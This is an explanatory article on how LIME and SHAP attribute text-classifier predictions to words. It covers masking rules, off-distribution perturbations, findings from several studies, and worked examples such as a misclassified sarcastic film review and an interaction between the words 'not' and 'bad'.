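# Why LIME and SHAP explain text less well than tables or images, and when to avoid them

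## How LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both divide the input into parts, remove or replace some of them, record how the output changes, and give each part a number, called its attribution, for how much it pushed the output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. In a table the parts are columns, in an image they are patches of pixels, and in a text they are usually words. Text is harder to handle this way because removing a word from a sentence can change what the other words mean. People still use both methods on text, and *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma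 and colleagues, 2026) describes LIME as still widely used because it is simple and general.

### The classifier and the review

A text classifier is a function f that takes a string and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. When the only classes are positive and negative, f(x) can stand for the probability that the text x is positive. Most current classifiers first split the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The later steps may involve millions of adjustable numbers that users often cannot see. LIME and the general form of SHAP do not need these numbers. Both methods are "model-agnostic", meaning that they only send strings to f and collect the probabilities it returns.

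A human reader sees the review "What a great movie! if you have no taste." as an insult. DistilBERT, a small neural network that other developers had trained further to sort sentences from film reviews, gives it a 99.98% probability of being positive. The figure comes from a programmer's debugging notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, which log the texts that the SHAP package sent to this classifier and the probabilities it returned. Anyone relying on the classifier would want to know which words led to this mistake.

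An explanation can be useful even when the prediction is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction put its weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts carried the same headers, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

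### LIME

LIME builds a simple model that approximates f only near one input. The steps below follow the LIME package's code for text, with its default settings.

The code first splits the review at spaces and punctuation, which leaves nine distinct words. The exclamation mark and the full stop stay in the text and never receive a score. The code then draws masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that record which words stay and which go. For each mask, it picks a number from one to nine with equal probability and removes that many randomly chosen words, so on average five of the nine disappear. Each mask produces a perturbation, which is an altered copy of the review. The code sends these copies to f along with the original, for a default total of 5,000 texts.

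| Mask (What, a, great, movie, if, you, have, no, taste) | Text sent to f | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | What a great movie! if you have no taste. | 1.00 |
| 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | What a movie! if you have no taste. | 0.97 |
| 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 | What a great movie! no taste. | 0.76 |
| 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 | great ! have no taste. | 0.41 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | ! taste. | 0.03 |

The weights in the last column make the imitation local: a text close to the original counts for more. LIME measures closeness on the masks, using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If s of the d distinct words are gone, the distance from the full review is D = 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

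π = exp(−D² / (2 × 0.25²)).

LIME's code multiplies the distance by 100 and sets the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls off, to 25. This is equivalent to using a width of 0.25 with the original distance. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the weight depends only on how many words are missing, so dropping "great" has the same effect on it as dropping "a". They also know of no principled way to choose the width, which can greatly affect the explanation. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

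The last step fits the surrogate, a simple model g that imitates f near this one review. It is linear: it starts from a constant and adds one weight for every word whose switch is on. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over all the perturbations, z is the altered text, z′ is its mask, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. The first term grows when g misses the classifier's output, and it grows most for misses on texts close to the original. In the 2016 paper Ω simply forbids any surrogate with more than K words, so that a person can take in the result at a glance. The package uses ridge regression, a linear fit with a mild penalty on large weights, and shows at most ten words unless the user asks for more. All nine words of this review would survive.

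The weights of the surrogate g are the explanation. In an example from the LIME package, a classifier gave a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. The surrogate assigned 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", so removing both words should lower the probability to roughly 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

By default, LIME gives each distinct word one switch, however often it occurs. If "good" appears ten times, as in an example from Mardaoui and Garreau, one zero in the mask deletes all ten. The LIME developers advise changing this default only if the classifier uses word order in some way. With that change, each position gets its own switch, and the placeholder UNKWORDZ replaces any word that is removed. DistilBERT and the other language models of its family use word order, so the default suits the word-counting classifiers of 2016 better than the ones that have since replaced them.

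Mardaoui and Garreau proved that when f is a linear model of text, LIME's score for a word is close to the word's true coefficient multiplied by its value in the document's numerical representation. They also proved that for simple decision trees, LIME gives large scores to the words that determine the prediction. One can understand both kinds of model by inspecting them directly, and the proofs do not extend to a network like DistilBERT.

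### SHAP

SHAP starts from a different problem, the fair division of a payoff. In cooperative game theory several players earn a sum together, and the Shapley value fixes what each should receive. Lundberg and Lee treat the parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the sum. Write v(S) for the output when only the parts in the set S are switched on. With n parts in all, the score of part i is

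φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out and |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Switch the parts on one at a time, in random order, and note how much the output moves when i comes on. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S precede i.

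The logged outputs for the film review are enough for a complete SHAP calculation if we split the review into two parts, the praise ("What a great movie!") and the jibe ("if you have no taste."). The log gives attributions in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a probability of 50% is zero and a probability near 0% or 100% is a large negative or positive number. To turn a part off, SHAP replaced each of its tokens with DistilBERT's mask symbol.

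| Parts switched on | Probability positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 33.4% | −0.69 |
| praise only | 99.98% | 8.45 |
| jibe only | 4.6% | −3.03 |
| both | 99.98% | 8.78 |

Two parts can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. The praise adds 9.14 if it comes first and 11.81 if it comes after the jibe, so its score is 10.47. The jibe subtracts 2.34 if it comes first and adds 0.33 if it comes after the praise, so its score is −1.00. The baseline and the scores add up to the output, −0.69 + 10.47 − 1.00 = 8.78. The calculation explains the classifier's mistake fairly well, since the jibe lowers the output on its own but not after the praise. However, the jibe's single score of −1.00 doesn't match its effect in either case.

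To justify this average over any other, Lundberg and Lee consider all additive explanations, which give each part one score and treat the output as a baseline plus the sum of the scores. These include LIME's surrogate. Lundberg and Lee then impose three conditions.

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the scores add up exactly to the model's output for the input in question.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
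- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part contributes as much as before or more, whatever else is switched on, the part's score does not fall.

Only the Shapley values meet all three. LIME's kernel and penalty are rules of thumb that can make the surrogate violate local accuracy, consistency or both, so its weights may not add up to the classifier's output. The theorem holds only for a given way of turning a mask back into an input. Defining "off" differently changes v, and therefore the unique solution. The theorem also assumes the additive form, so it doesn't guarantee that one score per word describes the model well.

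An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of parts, 512 of them for nine words and more than a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the 2017 paper, estimates the scores from a sample of masks. It fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares just as LIME does, but it drops the penalty and gives a mask with k of n parts switched on the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ],

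where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression over all masks returns the Shapley values. The resulting pattern is quite unlike LIME's. For nine words, a mask that keeps eight and a mask that keeps only one both weigh 0.111, and a mask that keeps four weighs 0.003. LIME all but ignores a text reduced to one word (0.03 against 0.97 for a text that lacks one), whereas KernelSHAP ranks the two equally. The full text and the empty text get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly at both.

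For classifiers like DistilBERT, the package uses another procedure, the partition explainer. It first joins neighbouring tokens into a tree. In the logged run, which counts punctuation marks as tokens, it joined "what" with "a", "great" with "movie", and "have" with "no" before adding "taste". The highest split inside the review fell between the praise and the jibe. The explainer then works down from the top of the tree. At each fork, it measures what each branch contributes with the other off and with the other on, as in the calculation above, then moves on to the smaller groups. Game theorists call the results Owen values. According to the SHAP developers, the computation grows with the square of the number of parts if the tree is balanced, whereas an exact KernelSHAP calculation grows exponentially.

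The final scores for the review were 3.89 each for "great" and "movie", 1.22 each for "What" and "a", 0.24 for the exclamation mark, and −0.17 for every token of the jibe, including its full stop. Some scores are tied because the code limits how many texts it sends to the classifier. When it reaches the limit, it divides the score of any unfinished group evenly among the group's tokens, so the tie between "great" and "movie" doesn't show that both words affected the classifier's output equally. The developers' guide, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, defends this sharing for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a continuous stretch of the input, but calls it potentially undesirable for tables. Raising the limit lets the code score tokens individually.

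### Tables, images and sentences as lists of switches

Both formulas use a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, so they work for any input that someone can translate into such a list. For a row in a table, such as a loan application with income, age and occupation, each column gets an entry in the mask. For an image, a separate program first divides the picture into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike, and each patch gets an entry. For a sentence, each word or token gets an entry.

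The translation limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so listing which patches are present or absent can't explain why the model chose that label.

Translating the switches back into an input for the model is harder. A loan model built for three columns will not accept two, and an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel. Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Each method therefore needs a removal rule that determines what replaces a part when its switch is off.

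In theory, SHAP treats hidden parts of an input the same way for every kind of data. It averages the model's output over the values those parts could take, given the parts that remain visible. These conditional averages are hard to obtain, so Lundberg and Lee allow an approximation that treats the parts as independent, which means the hidden values can come straight from other examples in the data. The SHAP package does this for tables, with up to 100 background rows by default. For images, SHAP's *API Reference* lists blurring and inpainting (filling the hidden area from its surroundings). For text, the package inserts one fixed substitute instead of averaging. It uses the tokenizer's mask symbol, or "…" if there is none, and can shrink a run of hidden tokens to a single symbol.

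LIME's rules differ again from one kind of data to the next.

| Input | One switch stands for | "Off" in LIME | "Off" in SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table row | a column | a new value, drawn at random to fit the training data | the average result over values from background rows |
| Image | a patch of pixels | a greyed-out patch | a blurred or filled-in patch |
| Sentence | a word (LIME) or a token (SHAP) | deletion of the word wherever it occurs | a mask symbol or "…" |

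In the first row of the table, both methods replace the hidden value with real or realistic ones. In the last row, which covers text, neither package by default replaces the hidden word with another that could fit in its place.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A list of scores can be implausible or unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Most readers would underline "if you have no taste" as the words that settle the film review's tone. An explanation of DistilBERT's output that underlined the same words would look sensible, but it would misdescribe the model, which had just classified the review as positive with near-certainty. The paper warns against conflating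 the two properties, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to another. LIME's package includes a modest test with every explanation, the surrogate's R², which is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear fit reproduces. A high R² is somewhat reassuring, but it measures how well the surrogate fits the classifier's responses to altered texts such as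 "great ! have no taste."

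## What happens when a feature is removed from a table, an image or a sentence

Whichever removal rule LIME or SHAP uses, it can produce an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. The model still returns a probability, but that number may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the feature's removal. This is a common objection to explaining text with either method, but it also applies to tables and images.

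### Rows that could not exist

SHAP fills a hidden column with values from other rows of the table. Each value is real, but the resulting row may be impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives as examples children who are retired and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

LIME changes each column without regard to the others, so an applicant's occupation can change to "retired" while the age stays at 24. Covert, Lundberg and Lee explain in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that LIME replaces a category with a different one and moves a number into a different range of the training data. They say this does not fully remove the column, because LIME avoids repeating the old value and so the new value still depends on it.

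Impossible rows can make an explanation wrong. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this on data for which the right answer was known. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 numbers. In 99% of the rows, all 20 numbers were noisy copies of one underlying value, either zero or one. In the other 1%, the first five numbers copied the opposite value. A model trained to spot these odd rows did so with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the first five columns the five largest scores. When the researchers filled hidden columns with values from unrelated rows, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. This method mixed values from "zero" rows and "one" rows, which created the same mismatch that the model was trained to detect. Far fewer explanations failed when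 the filled-in values fitted the visible ones.

The problem also affects an older technique, which shuffles a column across the whole dataset to measure how much a model relies on it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports that the shuffling made flexible models extrapolate far from any real data, and that this extrapolation was a significant source of error.

### Photographs that turn into crosswords

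Explanation methods may remove a region of a photograph by greying it, blurring it, repainting it, blacking it out or extending the colours of the neighbouring pixels into it. None of these is neutral. Covert and colleagues note, for example, that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. Such errors occurred whether the patches were important to the original prediction, unimportant or chosen at random. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

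This made LIME's explanations worse. The team ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, explanations made with any two colours agreed barely more than two random explanations would. The team also removed the top-ranked patches to see how soon the prediction changed, and LIME's ranking did no better than a random one.

A different kind of network, the vision transformer, avoided most of this. It cuts the picture into patches and processes them as tokens, much as a language model processes pieces of words, so researchers can leave some patches out altogether. With patches missing, the transformer either kept its prediction or moved to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Jain and colleagues regard words as easy to remove from sentences, in contrast to parts of images, which counts against any simple ranking with text at the bottom.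 But removing a patch is not quite like removing a word, because each patch token carries a record of its place in the picture and the remaining patches stay where they were. When LIME deletes a word, every later word moves forward.

A word such as "not" also cannot be partly removed, whereas a patch of an image can be slightly blurred. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method that gradually dims pixels and notes that the method cannot be applied directly to words.

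### Broken text and reversed meaning

Suppose a classifier flags reports of side effects, and someone wants to explain its output for the sentence "The drug did not cause harm." Deleting a word from the sentence can cause two unrelated problems.

One problem is that removing a word can break the sentence. Removing "cause" from "The drug did not cause harm" leaves "The drug did not harm", which lacks an object. Removing "drug" leaves "The did not cause harm", which is not English. A classifier trained on ordinary reports has not learned how to handle such text, so its output may be arbitrary.

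Removing a word can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Without "not", "The drug did not cause harm" becomes "The drug did cause harm", which is fluent English that a good classifier should flag. The output changes a lot, and "not" correctly receives a large score because it was keeping the output low.

In the film review, removing "have" from "if you have no taste" makes the phrase ungrammatical, and removing "no" turns the insult into a compliment: "What a great movie! if you have taste."

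Removing a word can break a sentence or reverse its meaning, and these problems call for different responses, though critics often treat them as one. More natural replacements might repair broken text, but they can't fix a reversal, because the altered text already reads naturally. Broken text also doesn't always mislead. Mihaila and colleagues illustrate the objection to it by shortening "The movie was bad" to "movie bad", which is ungrammatical, but no reader would take it for praise, and a classifier might not either.

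In practice, LIME has both problems at once. The drug sentence has six distinct words, and LIME's default sampling removes 3.5 of them on average. Of the sampled texts without "not", only about one in 21 keeps the other five words. LIME gives more weight to texts close to the original, but "The drug did cause harm" carries only about 18% of the weight among texts without "not". A few of the others are fluent, such as "The drug did harm", but many are fragments such as "The cause". Most of the evidence behind the score for "not" therefore comes from these other texts, even when a reader can see exactly why the word matters.

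### What deletion costs a classifier

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when words are removed. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, separately for three tasks. The first, SST, uses sentences from film reviews that are about 20 tokens long. In e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiRC, it judges answers to questions about a passage, and examples average 299 tokens.

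| Input to the classifier | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 87.83% | 90.92% | 69.10% |
| One token deleted | 84.31% (−3.52) | 86.00% (−4.92) | 68.00% (−1.10) |
| LIME's masks, about half the tokens deleted | 71.45% (−16.38) | 65.18% (−25.74) | 51.25% (−17.85) |

Deleting one token rarely changed the answer. Pham and colleagues conclude that the unnatural texts this produces do little harm, and they question whether methods that delete one word at a time need more realistic replacements. Replacing the token with BERT's own guess still lowered scores by 2.20, 4.86 and 0.24 points. On e-SNLI, a fluent substitute did almost as much damage as a deletion, which suggests that the missing information mattered more there than the broken grammar.

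LIME's masks, by contrast, cause large losses of 16 to 26 points. The losses on SST are perhaps surprising, because the classifier was trained on short phrases as well as whole sentences and so had already seen many fragments.

These losses are best read as an upper limit on the harm done by broken text, because some of the loss has other causes. Deleting half of a review at random will often remove the words that made it positive or negative, and a human reader would do worse on what is left too. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that masks removing half the words from longer film reviews frequently removed such words. Some deletions will also have reversed a review's meaning, so a classifier that judged the new text correctly was counted as wrong. LIME also gives less weight to its more damaged samples, so a text with half its words missing counts about half as much as the original.

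### Five removal rules compared

One way to separate strangeness from lost information is to remove the same tokens by different rules. The lost information is the same, so any difference in accuracy should come from the rule. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, using BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They trained ten copies of each model on film reviews and ten on SNLI, the sentence pairs from which e-SNLI derives, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random.

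| Removal rule | "The drug did not cause harm" without "not" | Accuracy compared with the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | all six words stay, but the network ignores "not" | best or second best |
| Mask symbol | "The drug did ___ cause harm" | best or second best |
| Deletion | "The drug did cause harm" | up to 4.72 points lower (RoBERTa, reviews) |
| Zero vector | the position stays, but the numbers that represent "not" become zeros | up to 10.45 points lower (BERT, reviews) |
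| Sampled words | for instance, "The drug did also cause harm" | often more than 10 points lower |

The choice of rule clearly matters, since SHAP's default of a mask symbol did better than LIME's default of deletion for these models. One reason may be that BERT and RoBERTa were first trained largely to predict masked words, so they had processed the symbol before they were trained on the task. Many newer models have no mask symbol. SHAP uses "…" for them instead, which Hase and colleagues did not test. The attention mask and the zero vector require access to the inside of the network, so someone who can only send text to a model and read its output can't use them.

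Sampled words, in the last row of the table, should produce the most natural text, yet accuracy was often lowest there. This is probably because a language model that fills in half a sentence may write a new sentence with a different correct label, while the test still scores the classifier against the old one. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of how strange the text is when a rule only removes words, but a poor one when the rule adds new words.

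The table also shows that the kind of failure depends on how the word is removed. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence, while masking it leaves the meaning unclear, since the blank could hold "not", "also" or "probably". An explanation based on deletion therefore compares the original with its opposite, and one based on masking compares it with an unfinished sentence. The two can give "not" quite different scores even when both are computed correctly.

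### Where a model's answer to a blank comes from

Hase and colleagues find that a lack of training on strange text is too weak a reason to call a model's output on such text meaningless. If a particular model becomes less confident when a token is removed, the removal caused the change. Training on incomplete texts might change the response, but it would also produce a different model.

Another objection is that masking a word can produce an explanation that doesn't reflect what the model learned from data, which is what readers expect it to show. Suppose someone uses a dictionary to train BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask symbol alone. The dictionary has no entry for the mask symbol, so the training data never determined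 the output for it. That output depends mostly on the network's random starting values and on settings chosen by its designers. Two copies of the model could therefore agree on every word in the dictionary and still produce different explanations.

DistilBERT gave the film review a 33.4% probability of being positive when every token was masked. SHAP measured all its scores from that baseline, even though ordinary training on film reviews does little to determine what the baseline will be.

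Hase and colleagues propose to fix this by adding incomplete texts to the training data. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label and only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. On incomplete text, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity caused much of the original loss, since the incomplete texts contained no more information than before. It also helps to interpret the large losses under LIME's masks, although the two experiments used different masks, so their results can't be subtracted from each other.

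Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy, and the explanation then describes the retrained model rather than the original. The masked copies also keep their original labels, even when the mask removes a word that changes the meaning. If it removes "not" from the drug sentence, the model is still trained to classify the drug as harmless.

### Confident answers from leftover words

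Strange input can make a model less accurate, but a model can also stay confident after almost every word of a sentence is removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that seemed to matter least, for as long as the model kept its answer. In one example, the model had a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the researchers cut the question to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

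The pattern held for questions about paragraphs, questions about images, and pairs of sentences. The shortened texts often had only one or two words, and people could not match the models on them. On the paragraph questions, human scores fell from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100. On sentence pairs where one sentence followed from the other, human accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. It fell less on contradictory pairs, from 76.2% to 60.6%, and hardly at all on neutral ones.

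LIME and SHAP both rely on the model's output falling when evidence is removed. If the model stays confident on a meaningless fragment of the sentence, both methods give the missing words little credit, and a remaining word can look sufficient by itself.

The researchers searched for these remnants, so the examples don't show how often a random mask would produce one. They also shortened only part of the input. The paragraph, the image or the other sentence stayed complete, and the model may have based its answer on that.

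Feng and colleagues also attribute some of the problem to the model rather than the explanation. In one example, the model read a paragraph about where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question meant, yet the model's answer and confidence barely changed. A method that removes one word at a time would give "Broncos" a low score, which would look wrong to a reader but correctly show that the model was not relying on the word. Cases are harder when the strange behaviour begins only after several words have been removed. Removing one word at a time would miss this behaviour, while LIME and SHAP would mix its effects into the scores without showing where they came from.

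The researchers then trained the models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and on the paragraph task the average length of the shortest question that preserved the model's answer rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. Hase and colleagues propose nearly the opposite training, which teaches a model to give the original label when most of the text is missing. Either approach can be sensible, depending on which words remain. A model can classify a review from the word "terrible" alone, but it can't answer a question from just the word "did". Without a general rule for what a model should output for a fragment, we can't say in general when its output is wrong.

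### Evidence from newer models

These experiments used old models. Feng and colleagues used networks that predate BERT, and the others used BERT and RoBERTa. Even in 2026, Mihaila and colleagues tested their alternative to LIME on BERT classifiers. A model trained on far more text, including typing errors, search queries and notes, may be less affected by missing words.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) ran a more recent test on all three kinds of data. They used a vision transformer on medical images, Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions, and XGBoost, a popular method for tables, on three sets of medical records. To remove features, they blacked out image patches, replaced words with a nonsense string much like LIME's placeholder, and replaced table entries with the column's average.

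They compared how often a model predicted each class on complete and incomplete inputs, rather than measuring accuracy alone. Missing information should cause more mistakes, but it need not make the model favour one class. A shift towards a particular class suggests that the model is treating the gaps as evidence. In one example, a brain scan classifier changed its output from "tumour" to "healthy" after the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible.

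The shift appeared in all three kinds of data and tended to grow as more of the input was removed. Changing the removal rule gave inconsistent results. For language, the alternative rule was to drop the words entirely, as LIME does by default. For tables, it was to use XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values, which made the shift worse on two of the three datasets.

Models retrained on incomplete inputs showed a larger shift on text than on images or tables. On a scale where zero means no shift, the two language datasets scored 0.170 and 0.152, the image datasets 0.027 or less, and the tables 0.007 or less. This is some of the most direct evidence that text is harder to handle, but the comparison was not controlled, because the models, tasks and removal rules all differed. A long exam question may also depend on a single phrase in a way that a scan does not.

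Sridhar and colleagues also fitted a small linear adjustment to the model's outputs, without changing the model itself, so that its predictions on incomplete inputs matched those on complete ones. This reduced the shift in all three kinds of data without harming accuracy. Since such a simple adjustment works, much of the problem may be a predictable bias in the outputs rather than something deep inside the model. However, their main test of whether the correction improves LIME and SHAP explanations used brain scans, so the benefit for text has yet to be shown. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, well behind those now in use.

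### Every string, or only real language

Whether strange inputs spoil an explanation depends on whether it is meant to describe f on every string someone might type or only on the kind of language f would be given in use. Researchers have argued over the same choice for tables.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the broader aim. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what a cause does, one sets it by hand and lets the others vary as they normally would, even if the resulting combination never occurs in nature. In their small supporting example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the program ignores x₂. The two columns are always equal in the data, and both are zero in half the rows and one in the rest. The example considers a row where both are one.

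If SHAP fills hidden columns without regard to the visible ones, x₂ correctly scores zero, because the program never uses it. If SHAP instead fills them with values that fit the visible ones, revealing x₂ first also reveals x₁, and the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Revealing x₂ after x₁ adds nothing, so the average contribution of x₂ is 1/4, the same as that of x₁.

Frye and colleagues defend the narrower aim because, they argue, a model's behaviour far from real data is uncontrolled. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the column for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. When hidden columns were filled with values from unrelated rows, the overall SHAP score for sex fell to zero. Other columns can reveal a person's sex, so the network could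 treat people almost exactly as before while the explanation showed no dependence on sex. When hidden columns were instead filled with values that fitted the visible ones, the two networks received similar explanations.

Each side has found a real defect in the other's method. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that the choice between the methods depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let simulated applicants change the features with the highest scores. Applicants lowered their predicted risk much more when the scores came from filling in removed columns without regard to the remaining ones. That method suits someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know about the bank's model. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and scores that accounted for the links between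 columns identified more of the 40. Those scores suit this purpose because the question is about biology and the model is only a tool for answering it.

More recent work has not settled which approach is better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. They argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should also state how the method removed features.

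The words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. Pham and colleagues found that BERT could predict the exact missing word in about 49% of cases on SST, 60% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. The choice between the two aims therefore matters a great deal for text.

If the aim is to describe f on every string, the off-distribution objection largely fails. The output for "great ! have no taste." is a fact about the classifier, and such facts are useful to an engineer who wants to know whether spammers can get past a filter by dropping words. But this aim does not fully justify the packages' default settings either. Janzing and colleagues would replace a removed feature with values from its normal range. For text, that would mean inserting words from unrelated sentences, as in "The drug did Tuesday cause harm." Deleting words or replacing them with mask symbols follows neither this approach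 nor any that Frye's team recommends, so these methods still need a separate justification.

If the aim is to describe f only on ordinary language, the objection is correct. Most of LIME's samples are then irrelevant or misleading, and so are SHAP's partly masked texts. A better method would fill each gap with words that fit, but this creates a problem like the one with x₂. When the surrounding words make a word almost certain, the replacement will usually be the same word, so the output hardly changes and the word scores close to zero even if the classifier depends on it.

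The reversed sentence, "The drug did cause harm", is acceptable on both views because someone could type it and it is ordinary English. The classifier's changed answer is therefore legitimate evidence, and the high score for "not" is justified. But the explanation assigns that score to "not" alone, although the word affected the answer only by negating "cause harm".

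## Why a separate score for each word misses context

In an additive explanation, a word adds the same amount to the output regardless of the words around it. But the effect of "not" depends on the word it negates. Two words interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and an additive explanation has to include that interaction in the scores for individual words. As a result, the scores can add up correctly and still mislead the reader.

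### "Not bad" in numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a film review contains the words "not bad" and is otherwise neutral. The table shows the probability of "positive" that a classifier returns when each of the two words is kept or removed, alongside the predictions of the best linear fit.

| "not" | "bad" | Probability positive | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.5 | 0.3 |
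| on | off | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| off | on | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| on | on | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The Shapley value averages a word's effect over the two possible orders.

- "not" adds 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if it comes after "bad". Its score is (−0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.30.
- "bad" adds 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if it comes after "not". Its score is (−0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.

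Deleting "bad" from this review halves the classifier's output, from 0.8 to 0.4, but the Shapley value of "bad" is 0 because it averages two large effects that cancel. A reader who sees only the scores, 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad", will conclude that the classifier ignored "bad". The reader can't detect the mistake by adding up the scores, because 0.5 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.8, as local accuracy requires. A second classifier that does ignore "bad", returning 0.8 whenever "not" is present and 0.5 otherwise, has the same Shapley values, baseline and output for this review.

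A linear fit that weights the four rows equally gives the same scores. The slope for "not" is the average output with the word minus the average without it, (0.4 + 0.8)/2 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.30. For "bad" it is (0.1 + 0.8)/2 − (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0. The average output is 0.45 and "not" is present in half the rows, so the intercept is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. The fit misses every row by 0.2, so its squared errors add up to 0.16. The outputs' squared distances from their average add up to 0.25, so R² = 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. For the classifier that ignores "bad", R² would be 1. A low R² is therefore a sign that the scores leave something out, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

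Removing one word at a time from the full review gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for "not" and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for "bad". These scores do show that "bad" matters, but they make it look like praise. They also add up to 1.1, although the two words together raised the output by only 0.3. The sum is too large because each score includes the whole interaction between the words, so the interaction is counted twice.

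The joint effect is the amount by which one word changes the effect of the other. "Bad" lowers the output by 0.4 on its own (from 0.5 to 0.1) and raises it by 0.4 after "not" (from 0.4 to 0.8), so the joint effect is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. It would be zero if the classifier added the two words' separate effects.

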